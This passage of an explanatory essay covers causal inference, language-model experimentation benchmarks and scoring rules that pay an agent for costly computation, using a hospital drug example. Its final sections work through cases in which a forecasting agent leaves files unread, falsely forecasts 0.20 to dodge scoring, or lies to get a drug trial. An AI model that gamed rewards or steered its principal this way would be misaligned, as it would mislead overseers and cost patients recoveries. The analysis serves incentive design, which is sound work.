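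A model trained on the hospital's records could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives the drug to a patient whose severity it can't observe. If it treats that choice as one made by a doctor who had examined the patient, it will infer that the case is probably severe and forecast a 26% chance of recovery instead of the correct 50%. The mistake also distorts what it learns from the outcome. If the patient recovers, the model will put the chance that the case was severe at 69% instead of the correct 20%, because 180 of the 260 treated patients who recovered in the records were severe cases.

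The remedy is to learn from the results of one's own actions, but not from the fact that one took them. For a hidden circumstance $s$, an action $a$ and an outcome $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(s \mid a,o) \propto P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(o \mid s,a), \qquad P(s \mid do(a),o) \propto P(s)\,P(o \mid s,a).$$

The left-hand formula includes $P(a \mid s)$, the chance that an expert would have acted this way in those circumstances. That term is useful for predicting an expert but misleading when the model chose the action itself.

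Using the right-hand formula requires knowing the causal graph. If the drug made cases severe, giving it would be a good reason to expect a severe case. The problem also disappears if the model can see everything the experts saw. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model either way of updating, depending on whether its errors are measured against what happened or against a counterfactual.

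### Learning to experiment from examples

A model trained only on other people's actions can still learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to imitate an expert in an artificial environment with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph. The expert first intervened on every variable in turn, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

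In all the training graphs, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the network on graphs in which E depended mostly on D. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue showed which five mattered, the network also learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that combination of variables.

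This worked because the network could intervene during the test, and because the expert didn't know the graph either and worked it out from results that were also in the records. But the expert in the prize example already knew where to look, so those records contain no example of finding out where the prize was. By the same reasoning, a model could learn how to test a drug from records of doctors running randomized trials, but not from records of doctors treating the patients who looked sickest.

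Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could apply intervention strategies to new cases, but only when its prompt included a few worked examples of experiments with explanations. More recent work trains language models to choose experiments directly. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives a small language model a causal graph, a measure of how poorly the current estimates fit each variable, and a summary of recent interventions. The model then proposes four candidate interventions. The argument for using a language model is that text contains many causal claims, so the model should start with some idea of what an intervention will do.

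### Do language models choose informative experiments?

Psychologists study causal learning with a machine that switches on when someone places the right objects on it. The rule is disjunctive if any one of those objects is enough, and conjunctive if all of them must be there together. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to work out the rule. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the models reliably found disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones, a bias that adult humans share.

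Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, repeated the comparison with six models and 306 adults. There were four objects, two of which mattered, and the models could test any combination. Each model had 24 trials with each kind of rule. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in all 24 disjunctive trials and 22 conjunctive ones. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 24 disjunctive trials and 8 conjunctive ones, and o4-mini solved 18 and 6. Among people who chose their own tests, 48 of 51 solved the disjunctive task and 34 of 51 the conjunctive one. The bias was still common, but the strongest model did better than the average adult.

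Agents can also waste experiments by testing only cases where they expect a "yes". *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapts a classic study of this habit. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, and has 45 turns to guess the rule and propose other triples to test. If the model sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers", testing 8, 10, 12 will give a "yes" even if the rule is "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong. Under the standard instructions, success rates for the eleven models ranged from 6% to 73%, and all of them proposed more triples that fit their current guess than ones that didn't. Models that proposed more triples that didn't fit their guess tended to succeed more often.

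Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts designed to reduce this bias in people. The first was an instruction to propose a triple opposite to the last in some respect, and the second was an instruction to track the rule and its complement together. For the six models that reasoned at length before answering, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the other five, the first prompt raised it from about 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. The task has no confounders, so it tests only whether models look for evidence against their guesses.

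### Good predictions from the wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a simulated laboratory with a randomly generated causal model, so they can't rely on remembered facts. An agent sees measurements of several crystals, experiments on one of them, and predicts the resonance frequency of another. It must also state the causal graph. *CausaLab* scores the graph with $F_1$, which is 1 only if the agent finds every arrow and adds no false ones.

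With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graphs scored 0.47. When it could also experiment, it predicted correctly 80% of the time and its graphs scored 0.80. A principal who checked only the predictions would have preferred the agent with the worse causal graphs.

In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it pick its own. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. Samiei and colleagues found a related effect in people. On the conjunctive task, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. The figure was 12% for those who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's.

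Both successful and failed agents in CausaLab used only about half of their allowed experiments. The failed ones usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted data they had already collected, so they weren't stuck in a steady state. Telling the agent to check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised accuracy on problems with four variables from 48% to 60%.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares language models with a standard statistical method that tests which variables are independent of one another, then intervenes to find the direction of any arrows the tests leave unsettled. Across 48 small graphs, the statistical method scored 42.7% on a version of $F_1$ that counts an arrow as correct only if it points the right way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, while random graphs scored 23.6%. About two thirds of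 the arrows the statistical method proposed were right, compared with just over a third for the language models, which proposed arrows too readily. Sonnet scored slightly higher (36.1%) when it could only observe, so running experiments did not improve its score. The samples were tiny, at most 50 observations, and Deb and colleagues describe the results as a calibration of their benchmark.

### Where investigations stop

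Data in real investigations can also be misleading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the games in *CausalGame* around selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders, which they note earlier tests of AI scientists left out. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes confounding and selection in a test of newer models. In this test, an agent has to repair a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, whose output has dropped. It has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, each yielding data on 400 units. The names and units are realistic, but the controls' causal roles are random, so the agent has to find out what they do.

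A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement of the best known repair. GPT-6 Astra found one in 53% of cases. It both found one and gave an adequate account of the causes in 43%, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Individual runs varied a lot, and Sol's three runs on the same 54 cases gave 43%, 22% and 31%. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues also traced how far each investigation got, with these results for the first run of each model:

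| Share of cases in which the agent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a relevant control on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Tried a working repair | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a working repair | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the causes | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

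Agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so most failures came from never trying one. The GPT-6 models usually found the right controls but missed the right dose or a second control. Opus often failed to test a relevant control in the helpful direction. In some cases, as with the hospital's drug, a confounder reversed the apparent effect of a control in the records. Astra repaired 56% of these cases, Sol 39% and Opus 38%.

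Agents do much better when someone tells them what to investigate. In a companion test, Gemini 3.1 Pro could request data to answer specific questions, such as whether one variable affects another, and it answered 96% correctly. In the repair task, it recommended a working repair in only 2% of cases. A hospital that asks its agent about the drug has already told it what to investigate.

A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. It repaired 51% of cases, almost as many as Astra. This makes the agents look less impressive, but the program kept all its data in memory. The agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, unless they wrote code to reread the rest. When Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave Astra the full history, the share of cases in which it both found a repair and explained the causes rose from 41% to 56%. Doubling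 the number of experiments raised that share for Opus by 13 percentage points.

No model repaired more than 6% of cases in which two independent causes had each lowered the output. The agents rarely recommended fixing both.

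## When does it pay an agent to answer without working the answer out?

An agent can have all the data it needs and still answer badly, because using the data takes work. Suppose the hospital's agent has every patient's file. A quick count shows that 26% of treated patients recovered. To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, the agent would have to read the files, check whether doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, and adjust for severity if so. If the extra reward for a better answer doesn't make up for this work, the agent does best to give its default answer, the best report it can make without the work.

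### Choosing how much to compute

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, imagine someone who is asked whether a given number is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" wins $1. Under ordinary decision theory, which leaves out the effort of finding the answer, the best choice is always to answer correctly. Most people without a computer would pass on all but the easy numbers.

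Suppose an agent is asked whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. If it thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, guessing earns nothing on average, so it should pass rather than guess. A test that is right 90% of the time earns $800 on average, so the agent should run it if the effort costs less than $799.

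If someone instead picks the number at random from those below $2^{40}$, fewer than 4% of the candidates are prime. Saying "not prime" without looking then wins about $925 on average, and even a perfect test could add only about $75. The value of a good algorithm therefore depends on how well the agent can do without it, a point Halpern and Pass make with different payoffs.

They model the agent as choosing an algorithm $M$ to maximize

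$$\sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\,t,\,M(s,t),\,C(M,s,t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the question, $s$ is the state of the world, $M(s,t)$ is the algorithm's answer and $C$ is its complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or any other resource it uses. The agent may not know how long an algorithm will run or how often it is right, so $s$ includes these facts too. Some states are therefore mathematically impossible. For example, 91 is not prime, but an agent that hasn't checked may give some probability to a state in which it is. Halpern and Pass allow this because an agent that ruled out every impossible state would know all the answers before computing them.

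An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop reading evidence. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent reads as many noisy signals as it likes, then guesses whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. The agent then guesses correctly 70% of the time after one signal, 78% after three, and 84% after five. If a correct guess adds 1 to its payoff and each signal it reads subtracts 0.03, an agent that decides in advance how many signals to read will read three and ignore the rest. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give early evidence too much weight. An agent reading the hospital's files in order might stop before it reaches the ones that show how severity affected treatment.

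Information can also be valuable just because it reduces the computation an agent has to do. Halpern and Pass describe a safe that contains a secret number and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret number, but it cuts the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, a doctor who tells the agent to look at severity may give it no new facts about the patients but spare it from checking every other variable in the files.

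### What a computation is worth

To see how much the hospital's agent gains by adjusting for severity, suppose a coin flip decides which patients get the drug from now on, and the hospital rewards the agent according to the Brier score of its forecast for treated patients. The causal answer then scores best, and the agent's report can't affect who gets treated.

Let $X$ be the answer the computation would give. The agent doesn't know $X$ yet, but it has beliefs about it, with mean $m$. If it doesn't compute, its best report is $m$, and it expects a score of $-m(1-m)$. If it does compute, it will report $X$ and expect $-X(1-X)$, which averages $-m + E[X^2]$ over the answers it might find. The gain from computing is therefore

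$$\big(-m + E[X^2]\big) - \big(-m + m^2\big) = E[X^2] - m^2 = \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

So under the Brier score, a computation is worth the variance of its answer, as the agent sees it beforehand.

Suppose the agent thinks adjusting for severity is equally likely to give 0.50 or to leave the figure at 0.26. Its default answer is the average, 0.38, for which it expects a score of −0.2356. If it computes, it will expect −0.25 if the result is 0.50 and −0.1924 if it is 0.26, an average of −0.2212. Computing is therefore worth 0.0144, or $0.12^2$, per unit of reward, and the agent computes only if the work costs less than that. If the hospital pays $100 times the score, computing is worth $1.44. If the work costs the agent $2, the hospital would have to pay about $139 times the score to make it worthwhile.

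An agent that is confidently wrong has even less reason to compute. If it sees only a 5% chance that the answer is 0.50, it will answer 0.272 without computing, and it expects computing to raise its score by only 0.0027. If the answer is 0.50, computing would raise its expected score by 0.052, about 19 times as much as it thought.

The agent's gain from working out the answer also has little to do with the hospital's. Suppose the agent thinks adjustment is equally likely to give recovery rates of 0.50 with treatment and 0.25 without, or to leave them at 0.26 and 0.41. Its default answers are the averages, 0.38 with treatment and 0.33 without. A hospital that acts on them treats everyone, and on the agent's beliefs 38% of patients will recover. If the agent did the work, the hospital could treat patients in the first case and not in the second, and on average 45.5% would recover. The agent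 may skip the work to save a little effort, even though by its own beliefs doing it would lead to an average of 75 more recoveries per thousand patients.

### An honest answer that tells the hospital nothing

The default answer of 0.38 is honest, since it is the probability the agent gives to recovery. It is also calibrated by the agent's own beliefs, meaning that events it calls 38% likely happen 38% of the time. If the agent gave the same answer in many hospitals like this one, it would expect half of them to have a recovery rate of 50% and half a rate of 26%, so that 38% of all their treated patients would recover. A principal who checked the answer for lies or overconfidence would find neither.

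But the agent would have reported 0.38 whichever kind of hospital it was in, so the report doesn't help this hospital find out which kind it is. A strictly proper score doesn't prevent this, because it gives the agent an incentive to report what it believes but may not give it enough incentive to find out more. The hospital also can't tell from the number whether the agent did the work, because an agent that had read every file and found a true rate of 0.38 would have reported the same figure.

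The agent's report of 0.38 is honest even if its causal graph and files together imply 0.50. An agent that hasn't done the calculation doesn't believe 0.50, and would be guessing if it said so. Calling the report dishonest treats the agent as if it already knew everything its model implies. The agent can resolve its uncertainty by doing the calculation, whereas an agent choosing between two causal graphs that fit the same records needs new evidence or a new assumption.

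### Paying for an appraisal nobody can check

The problem gets worse if the principal can never check the answer. Segal-Halevi, Alkoby and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent*, consider someone who owns a used car and wants a dealer to work out its value. If the owner simply pays for an appraisal, the dealer can take the money and make up a number.

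The dealer can follow the cooperative strategy, inspecting the car and using what it finds, or the heuristic strategy, skipping the inspection and relying on what similar cars are usually worth. To give the dealer a reason to cooperate, the owner offers to sell the car. She secretly draws a price $r$, and the dealer names a bid. If the bid is at least $r$, the dealer buys the car for $r$; otherwise she keeps it. The bid affects whether the dealer buys but not the price, so a dealer that knows the car's value $v$ does best by bidding $v$. A dealer that hasn't inspected the car bids the average value.

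The incentive to inspect is greatest when the secret price is almost always equal to the average value. The heuristic dealer then gains nothing on average, whether it buys or not. The cooperative dealer buys only cars that are worth more than the price, and expects to gain

$$E[\max(0,\, v - E[v])].$$

Segal-Halevi and colleagues prove that some distribution of secret prices can make the dealer inspect and bid honestly if and only if the inspection costs less than this expected gain. If the car could be worth anything from $0 to $80,000 with equal probability, the expected gain is $10,000. An inspection costs far less, say $200, so the sale has to be possible only about 2% of the time. The owner loses slightly more than $200 on average, about what an inspection would have cost her if she could have done it herself.

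The method works only if the dealer wants the car and the owner is willing to part with it. The owner also needs to know how car values are distributed. Segal-Halevi and colleagues found two other mechanisms that work up to the same inspection cost, and they conjecture that no mechanism can work at a higher one.

The hospital could use the same idea by offering the agent, for 38 cents, a contract that pays $1 if a treated patient recovers. Without working out the answer, the agent expects to break even. If it does work out the answer, it buys when the answer is 0.50 and refuses when it is 0.26, so it gains 12 cents half the time, or 6 cents on average. That is about four times what the same work earns under a Brier score paid in dollars.

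### Scoring rules that pay for effort

Since the hospital can observe recoveries, it can also design a scoring rule specifically to reward work. In Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, a forecaster either makes an effort and gets a better-informed belief, or doesn't. Payments must lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the principal could strengthen any incentive just by paying more. If $G(p)$ is the score an honest forecaster with belief $p$ expects, the gain from effort is

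$$E[G(X)] - G(m).$$

Every proper rule has a convex $G$, meaning that its graph never bends downward, so effort never lowers the expected score. The rule that rewards effort most has a $G$ shaped like a V, with its point at $m$, the belief the forecaster starts with. Its value to the forecaster is

$$\frac{E[\max(0,\, X-m)]}{\max(m,\,1-m)}.$$

The numerator is the dealer's gain from inspecting the car. For the hospital's agent, the corresponding gain is 0.06, and dividing it by 0.62 gives 0.097. That is almost seven times the 0.0144 the agent earns for the same work under the Brier score.

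*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes such a rule as a choice between two bets. In the hospital, a report above 0.38 would pay the agent 1 if the patient recovers, and a report below 0.38 would pay 0.613 if the patient doesn't. Without doing the work, the agent expects 0.38 from either bet. If it does the work and finds a 0.50 chance of recovery, it bets on recovery and expects 0.50. If it finds a 0.26 chance, it bets against recovery and expects $0.74 \times 0.613 = 0.454$. These average 0.477, which is 0.097 more than the agent expects without doing the work.

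This rule no longer gives the agent a strict reason to report 0.50 rather than 0.90, because both reports lead to the same bet. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this while sacrificing very little. If the hospital bases 10% of the payment on the Brier score, the work is still worth about 0.089.

The hospital also has to know roughly where the agent's default answer lies. The following values come from working out the two bets for different dividing lines, first when the agent expects to find 0.50 or 0.26, and then when it expects to find 0.44 or 0.32:

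| Scoring rule | Value of computing, 0.50 or 0.26 | Value of computing, 0.44 or 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Two bets, dividing line at 0.38 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Two bets, dividing line at 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Two bets, dividing line at 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With the dividing line at 0.50, the agent never does better by betting on recovery, whatever it finds, so it has no reason to find out. The Brier score always rewards some work, but rewards small improvements very weakly. If the possible answers are half as far apart, computing is worth half as much under the best pair of bets and a quarter as much under the Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that no rule that is independent of the agent's starting belief can have a worst case more than 32 times better than the Brier score's. A hospital that knows nothing about the agent's default answer might therefore reasonably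 stay with the Brier score.

This is harder when an agent works in stages, because its default answer changes as it learns. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* points out that the best rule for rewarding effort at one time isn't the best at an earlier time. A pair of bets that gets the agent to start reading the files may give it no reason to finish.

If the hospital asks many questions at once, averaging the scores can also weaken the incentive to work out the answers. Li and colleagues found this problem in peer grading, where students predict how a teacher will mark another student's work on several criteria. Averaging spreads the reward over all the criteria, including those where the student learns nothing from reading carefully. Their alternative lets the student choose, after reading, which criterion will count. Students then earn most by finding something they couldn't have guessed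 from the class average, such as a rare mistake.

Other models lead to other scoring rules. According to Li and colleagues, Osband (1989) let the forecaster choose from a continuous range of effort, put extra constraints on the scoring rule, and found that the best one is quadratic, like the Brier score. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert predicting tomorrow's flip of a biased coin, who can pay to flip it as often as she likes today. Their poster compares her to a weather forecaster who can run one costly simulation after another. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), they define an index that measures how large an error each proper scoring rule leaves, and find the rule with the best index.

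Under the Brier score, precision improves slowly as the penalty for computation falls. Suppose the expert thinks every bias is equally likely and decides in advance to make $n$ flips. Her expected squared error is then $\frac{1}{6(n+2)}$, so the next flip reduces it by roughly $\frac{1}{6n^2}$. If the penalty is 0.0001 per flip, she makes 39 flips and is typically wrong by about 0.064. If the penalty is a hundred times smaller, she makes 406 flips, and her typical error falls only to 0.020.

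Li and colleagues observe that when each flip costs almost nothing, the expert learns the coin's bias almost perfectly under any of these rules, so choosing the best one makes little difference. The choice of rule matters much more when the agent must either do a whole piece of work or skip it, as the hospital's agent must.

### Asking for the work and not just the answer

In all these schemes, the principal asks for an answer and then pays for it. Economists usually assume that a principal loses nothing by using such a simple procedure, because of the revelation principle. Under this principle, anything a complicated procedure can achieve can also be achieved by asking people what they privately know, with rules that make honesty their best policy. The principal takes the strategy each person would have used in the complicated procedure and carries it out for them.

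This argument assumes that people already know what they will report. Celis, Karlin and colleagues (2012) explain in *Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* why it fails for agents that must spend money or effort to find out. Such agents may want to learn something about the others before deciding whether to do so. In a Japanese auction, the price rises and bidders drop out as it gets too high for them. A bidder can wait to see how many rivals remain before paying for an appraisal, which she can't do if everyone submits a sealed bid at once.

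An example in *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2012) shows that whether an agent works out its answer can depend on the order in which agents report. Four agents want to know whether their secret bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are all the same. The correct answer is worth 1 to each of them. Three can look up their bits for free, but the fourth has to pay 0.4. If all four must report at once, the fourth agent's bit matters only if the other three agree, which happens a quarter of the time. It earns 0.6 by looking up its bit and 0.875 by guessing that the bits differ, so it guesses. But if the other three report first and agree, the fourth agent knows that the answer depends on its bit. Guessing now earns only 0.5, while looking up its bit still earns 0.6, so it looks.

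A price can also determine whether working out the answer is worthwhile. In an example from Celis and colleagues, a buyer can get a used car for $8,000 and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from $5,000 to $10,000. She expects it to be worth $7,500, so she wouldn't buy it without an inspection. If an inspection would tell her the exact value, she would buy the car 40% of the time and gain $1,000 on average when she did, so she should pay up to $400 for the inspection. If it costs $200, she will pay for it only when the car's price is between about $6,400 and $8,600. At lower prices she buys the car without an inspection, and at higher prices she doesn't buy it, because an inspection is too unlikely to change her mind.

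Larson and Sandholm (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, show that redefining what an agent reports can save the revelation principle. The agent would have to report its algorithms, their performance and running costs, and the details of its problem instead of its answer. The principal would then do the computing for the agent and charge it for the cost. Larson and Sandholm consider this unrealistic, and a hospital that could do its agent's computing wouldn't need to ask the agent.

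They also prove that no procedure whose outcome depends on what the agents do can meet all three of their goals for every kind of agent that has to compute or gather information. The procedure would have to leave the computing to the agents, never give an agent a reason to work on someone else's problem, and never reward an agent for making others believe that its true preferences are impossible.

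Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, offer a more useful replacement for the revelation principle. It applies to procedures in which each agent has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Any such procedure has an equivalent in which the principal repeatedly asks an agent to do a particular piece of work and report the result, and the agent does best by doing the work and reporting honestly. They call this a dynamically direct mechanism. They also show that when a single item is sold to agents who can investigate only their own independent values, offering it to one buyer at a time at a fixed price always gives buyers such a strategy, and in some settings no other kind of auction does.

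The hospital could do the same by first asking the agent whether doctors treated severely ill patients more often, then asking for the recovery rates at each level of severity, and only then asking for the adjusted figure. But it would need a reward that makes each step worth doing, or the agent could make up the intermediate results as easily as the final one. Thompson and Leyton-Brown themselves call dynamically direct mechanisms impractical, because the principal has to know how each agent works things out and what that costs the agent.

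### Does a trained model pay for thinking?

These theories describe an agent that weighs the benefits of thinking against the time and computation it takes. A language model may never do this, but training can still produce one that behaves as if it did. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) distinguishes between lowering an agent's utility as it uses more computation and limiting how much it can use. Developers can do either to a language model.

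Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in tokens that are each a word or a piece of one. Developers who want shorter answers can subtract a small penalty for each token from the reward during training. Suppose adjusting for severity takes 500 tokens, and the rest of the reward is the Brier score. The adjustment then raises the reward by 0.0144 before the penalty. If the penalty is 0.00001 per token, it totals 0.005, and training favors making the adjustment. If the penalty is 0.00005 per token, it totals 0.025, and training favors the default answer. Under the best pair of bets, the adjustment would raise the reward by 0.097 before the penalty, so training would favor it at either rate.

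This can happen even if the model has no information about the penalty, and the habit can persist when the model is in use and length carries no penalty.

Even without a penalty, a reward of 0.0144 might be too small to influence training reliably, because the Brier score on a single patient depends heavily on whether that patient happens to recover. If developers scored default answers on one group of patients and worked-out answers on another, each group would need about 700 patients before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Scoring both kinds of answer on the same patients would take only about 250 patients. Developers who know the true recovery rates could avoid most of the noise by scoring the answers against those rates instead.

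A token budget, by contrast, limits how much work the model can do. The model gives up nothing by doing work that fits within the budget, unless it has to answer several questions with the same tokens, since work on one then leaves fewer for the others. If the work doesn't fit, the model can't do it, however large the reward.

The model's depth also limits what it can work out. A typical language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something. If the hospital demands a number immediately, the model may be unable to sort the patients by severity and adjust for it before answering. Training would then favor 0.38 as the best forecast the model can produce. Letting the model write out intermediate steps would ease this limit, but increasing its reward would not.

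Halpern and Pass also point out that it matters whether an agent chooses its algorithm before or after it sees the question. For any single number, the fastest way to determine correctly whether it is prime is to run a program that just prints the right answer, but it is hard to know which program that is. Developers fix a language model's parameters before anyone asks it about a new hospital, so the model resembles an agent that chooses its algorithm in advance. If the same causal question comes up often in training, storing the answer takes less computation than working it out each time. The model may then give the stored answer for a hospital where it is wrong, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

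A developer can sometimes tell whether a model skipped the working because its training discouraged the effort or because it couldn't do it. If the model's answer changes from 0.38 to 0.50 as soon as it is allowed to write more, it lacked the room to work the answer out. If it has plenty of room and still answers 0.38, the developer can retrain it with a smaller length penalty or a rule that rewards effort more. If that doesn't help either, the model may be unable to do the adjustment at all.

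## How do rewards, learning and the cost of thinking act on one another?

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. The three invented cases below show how. They use the Brier loss, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The agent aims only to minimize its expected total loss and has no other stake in what happens to the patients. The hospital takes the agent's forecasts at face value and picks the option with the higher forecast, except where chance decides. It can score only the forecast for the option the patient got.

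### Thinking about an option the hospital rarely uses

When every forecast for a treated patient counts, checking whether severity distorts the records is worth 0.0144 per patient to the agent. If the hospital gives the drug at random to a share $p$ of patients, the check lowers the agent's loss only on those patients, so it is worth $0.0144p$ per patient, or 0.00072 at $p = 0.05$. If the agent expects the hospital never to give the drug, the check is worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to find out what the drug does.

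Inverse-probability weighting restores the full 0.0144, because the hospital divides each loss by the probability of the option it drew. But at $p = 0.05$, this makes every loss for a treated patient 20 times as large. If the agent forecasts 0.38 and the patient recovers, its loss is 7.69 instead of 0.38. A risk-averse agent would move its forecasts toward 0.5 to reduce its worst possible loss, and larger losses strengthen that incentive. Weighting also doesn't produce more data, so developers who need 250 treated patients to tell a worked-out answer from a default one still need about 5,000 patients in all.

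So far, the agent's work hasn't affected who gets the drug. If it does, the work can have a negative value for the agent. Suppose the agent knows that 25% of patients recover without the drug. It thinks a careful reading of the files would reveal the recovery rate with the drug, with a 30% chance that the rate is 50% and a 70% chance that it is 10%. Without reading them, it honestly reports 0.22 for the drug, the hospital withholds the drug, and the agent expects a loss of 0.1875. If it reads the files and finds 50%, an honest report gets the drug used and raises its expected loss to 0.25. On average, the agent's expected loss is 0.206 if it reads the files and reports honestly, compared with 0.1875 if it doesn't read them.

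The agent would therefore leave the files unread even if reading them took no effort, although reading them would give the hospital 75 more recoveries per thousand patients on average. By leaving them unread, it steers the decision without lying. Weighting the scores helps, because the same reading is then worth 0.0336, the variance of the answer.

### A doubt that nobody resolves

Next, suppose the agent thinks the drug is equally likely to work for 30% or 70% of patients, and only trying it can show which. Without the drug, 25% recover. An honest agent reports 0.50 for the drug, the hospital uses it, and the agent expects a loss of 0.25 on the first patient.

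If that patient recovers, the agent puts the chance of the higher rate at 0.7, and its forecast for the next patient becomes $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If the patient does not recover, its forecast becomes 0.42. Either way, its expected loss falls to $0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.2436$. With enough patients it will learn the true rate, and its expected loss will settle at 0.21.

If the agent instead reports 0.20 for the drug, the hospital withholds it and the agent expects to lose 0.1875 on every patient. Learning never makes honest reporting the better choice for the agent, because even an agent with full knowledge would find the drug's results harder to predict than the results of doing nothing.

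The lie also keeps the agent ignorant. It doesn't believe the 0.20 it reports, but it never finds out whether the rate is 30% or 70%. It also gains nothing by studying whatever evidence it has, because nobody scores its forecast for the drug. If the hospital repaired the reward after ten years, the agent would honestly report 0.50, because it would have learned nothing about the drug in that time.

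With other numbers, learning can favor honesty for a while. If the two possible rates were 30% and 90%, full knowledge would bring the average loss down to 0.15. An agent that expected to forecast for many patients would then accept higher losses at first to learn which rate was correct. But if the results showed that the rate was probably 30%, it would go back to reporting 0.20, since a loss of 0.21 is still worse than one of 0.1875. Because the agent had earlier been honest about the drug's promise, the hospital would see this false report as an honest change of mind.

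Steering gains an agent 0.0625 per patient on the Brier loss but leads to an average of 0.25 fewer recoveries per patient. An agent with an outside goal of helping patients recover will therefore report honestly instead of steering if it values a recovery at more than 0.25 on the scale of the Brier loss.

### Lying to get a trial

An agent may also exaggerate what a drug can do. Suppose the hospital knows that 75% of patients recover without treatment. A new drug works either for everyone or for nobody, with equal probability, so treating one patient would show which. An honest agent reports 0.50, and the hospital never tries the drug.

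If the agent reports 0.76 instead, the hospital tries the drug. The false forecast has an expected loss of $0.25 + 0.26^2 = 0.3176$, compared with 0.1875 for an honest one. The agent then knows whether the drug works and can report that honestly. If it does, the hospital uses it and the agent loses nothing. If not, the agent's expected loss returns to 0.1875. Its expected loss on each later patient is therefore about 0.094, half of what it was.

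| Number of patients | Agent's total loss if honest | Agent's total loss if it lies once | Recoveries if honest | Recoveries if it lies once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.318 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.411 | 1.50 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.505 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 3.00 | 3.125 |

The lie lowers the agent's total reward over two patients but raises it over three. From the fourth patient on, the patients benefit too, so the hospital should have wanted this trial. It didn't order one because a forecast of 0.50 doesn't show whether a trial is worthwhile. An honest agent would forecast 0.50 both for a drug that works for everyone or nobody and for a drug that works for exactly half of all patients, but only the first is worth testing on one patient. The hospital could find out which kind of drug it has by also asking what the agent would forecast after a success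 and after a failure.

If the hospital instead relies on the agent for both numbers, the agent can get its trial by reporting 0.49 for no treatment, which nobody will check, and an honest 0.50 for the drug. Over just two patients, this lowers its total loss from 0.375 to 0.344. If the drug turned out to be useless, the agent could do even better by claiming that nobody recovers without treatment. The hospital would then keep using the drug, and the agent could predict every failure perfectly.

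Weighted scores don't remove this motive, and here they strengthen it. Suppose the hospital follows the higher forecast 95% of the time and weights the losses. The lie raises the chance that the first patient gets the drug from 5% to 95%. Under weighting, the drug forecast counts in full on every later patient, so knowing the answer is worth 0.25 each time. With only one later patient, the lie gains $0.90 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ and loses 0.0676. The honesty guarantee that Chen, Kash and colleagues proved doesn't cover this agent, which gives up some reward on one report to do better on the next.

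### Forecasters who look ahead

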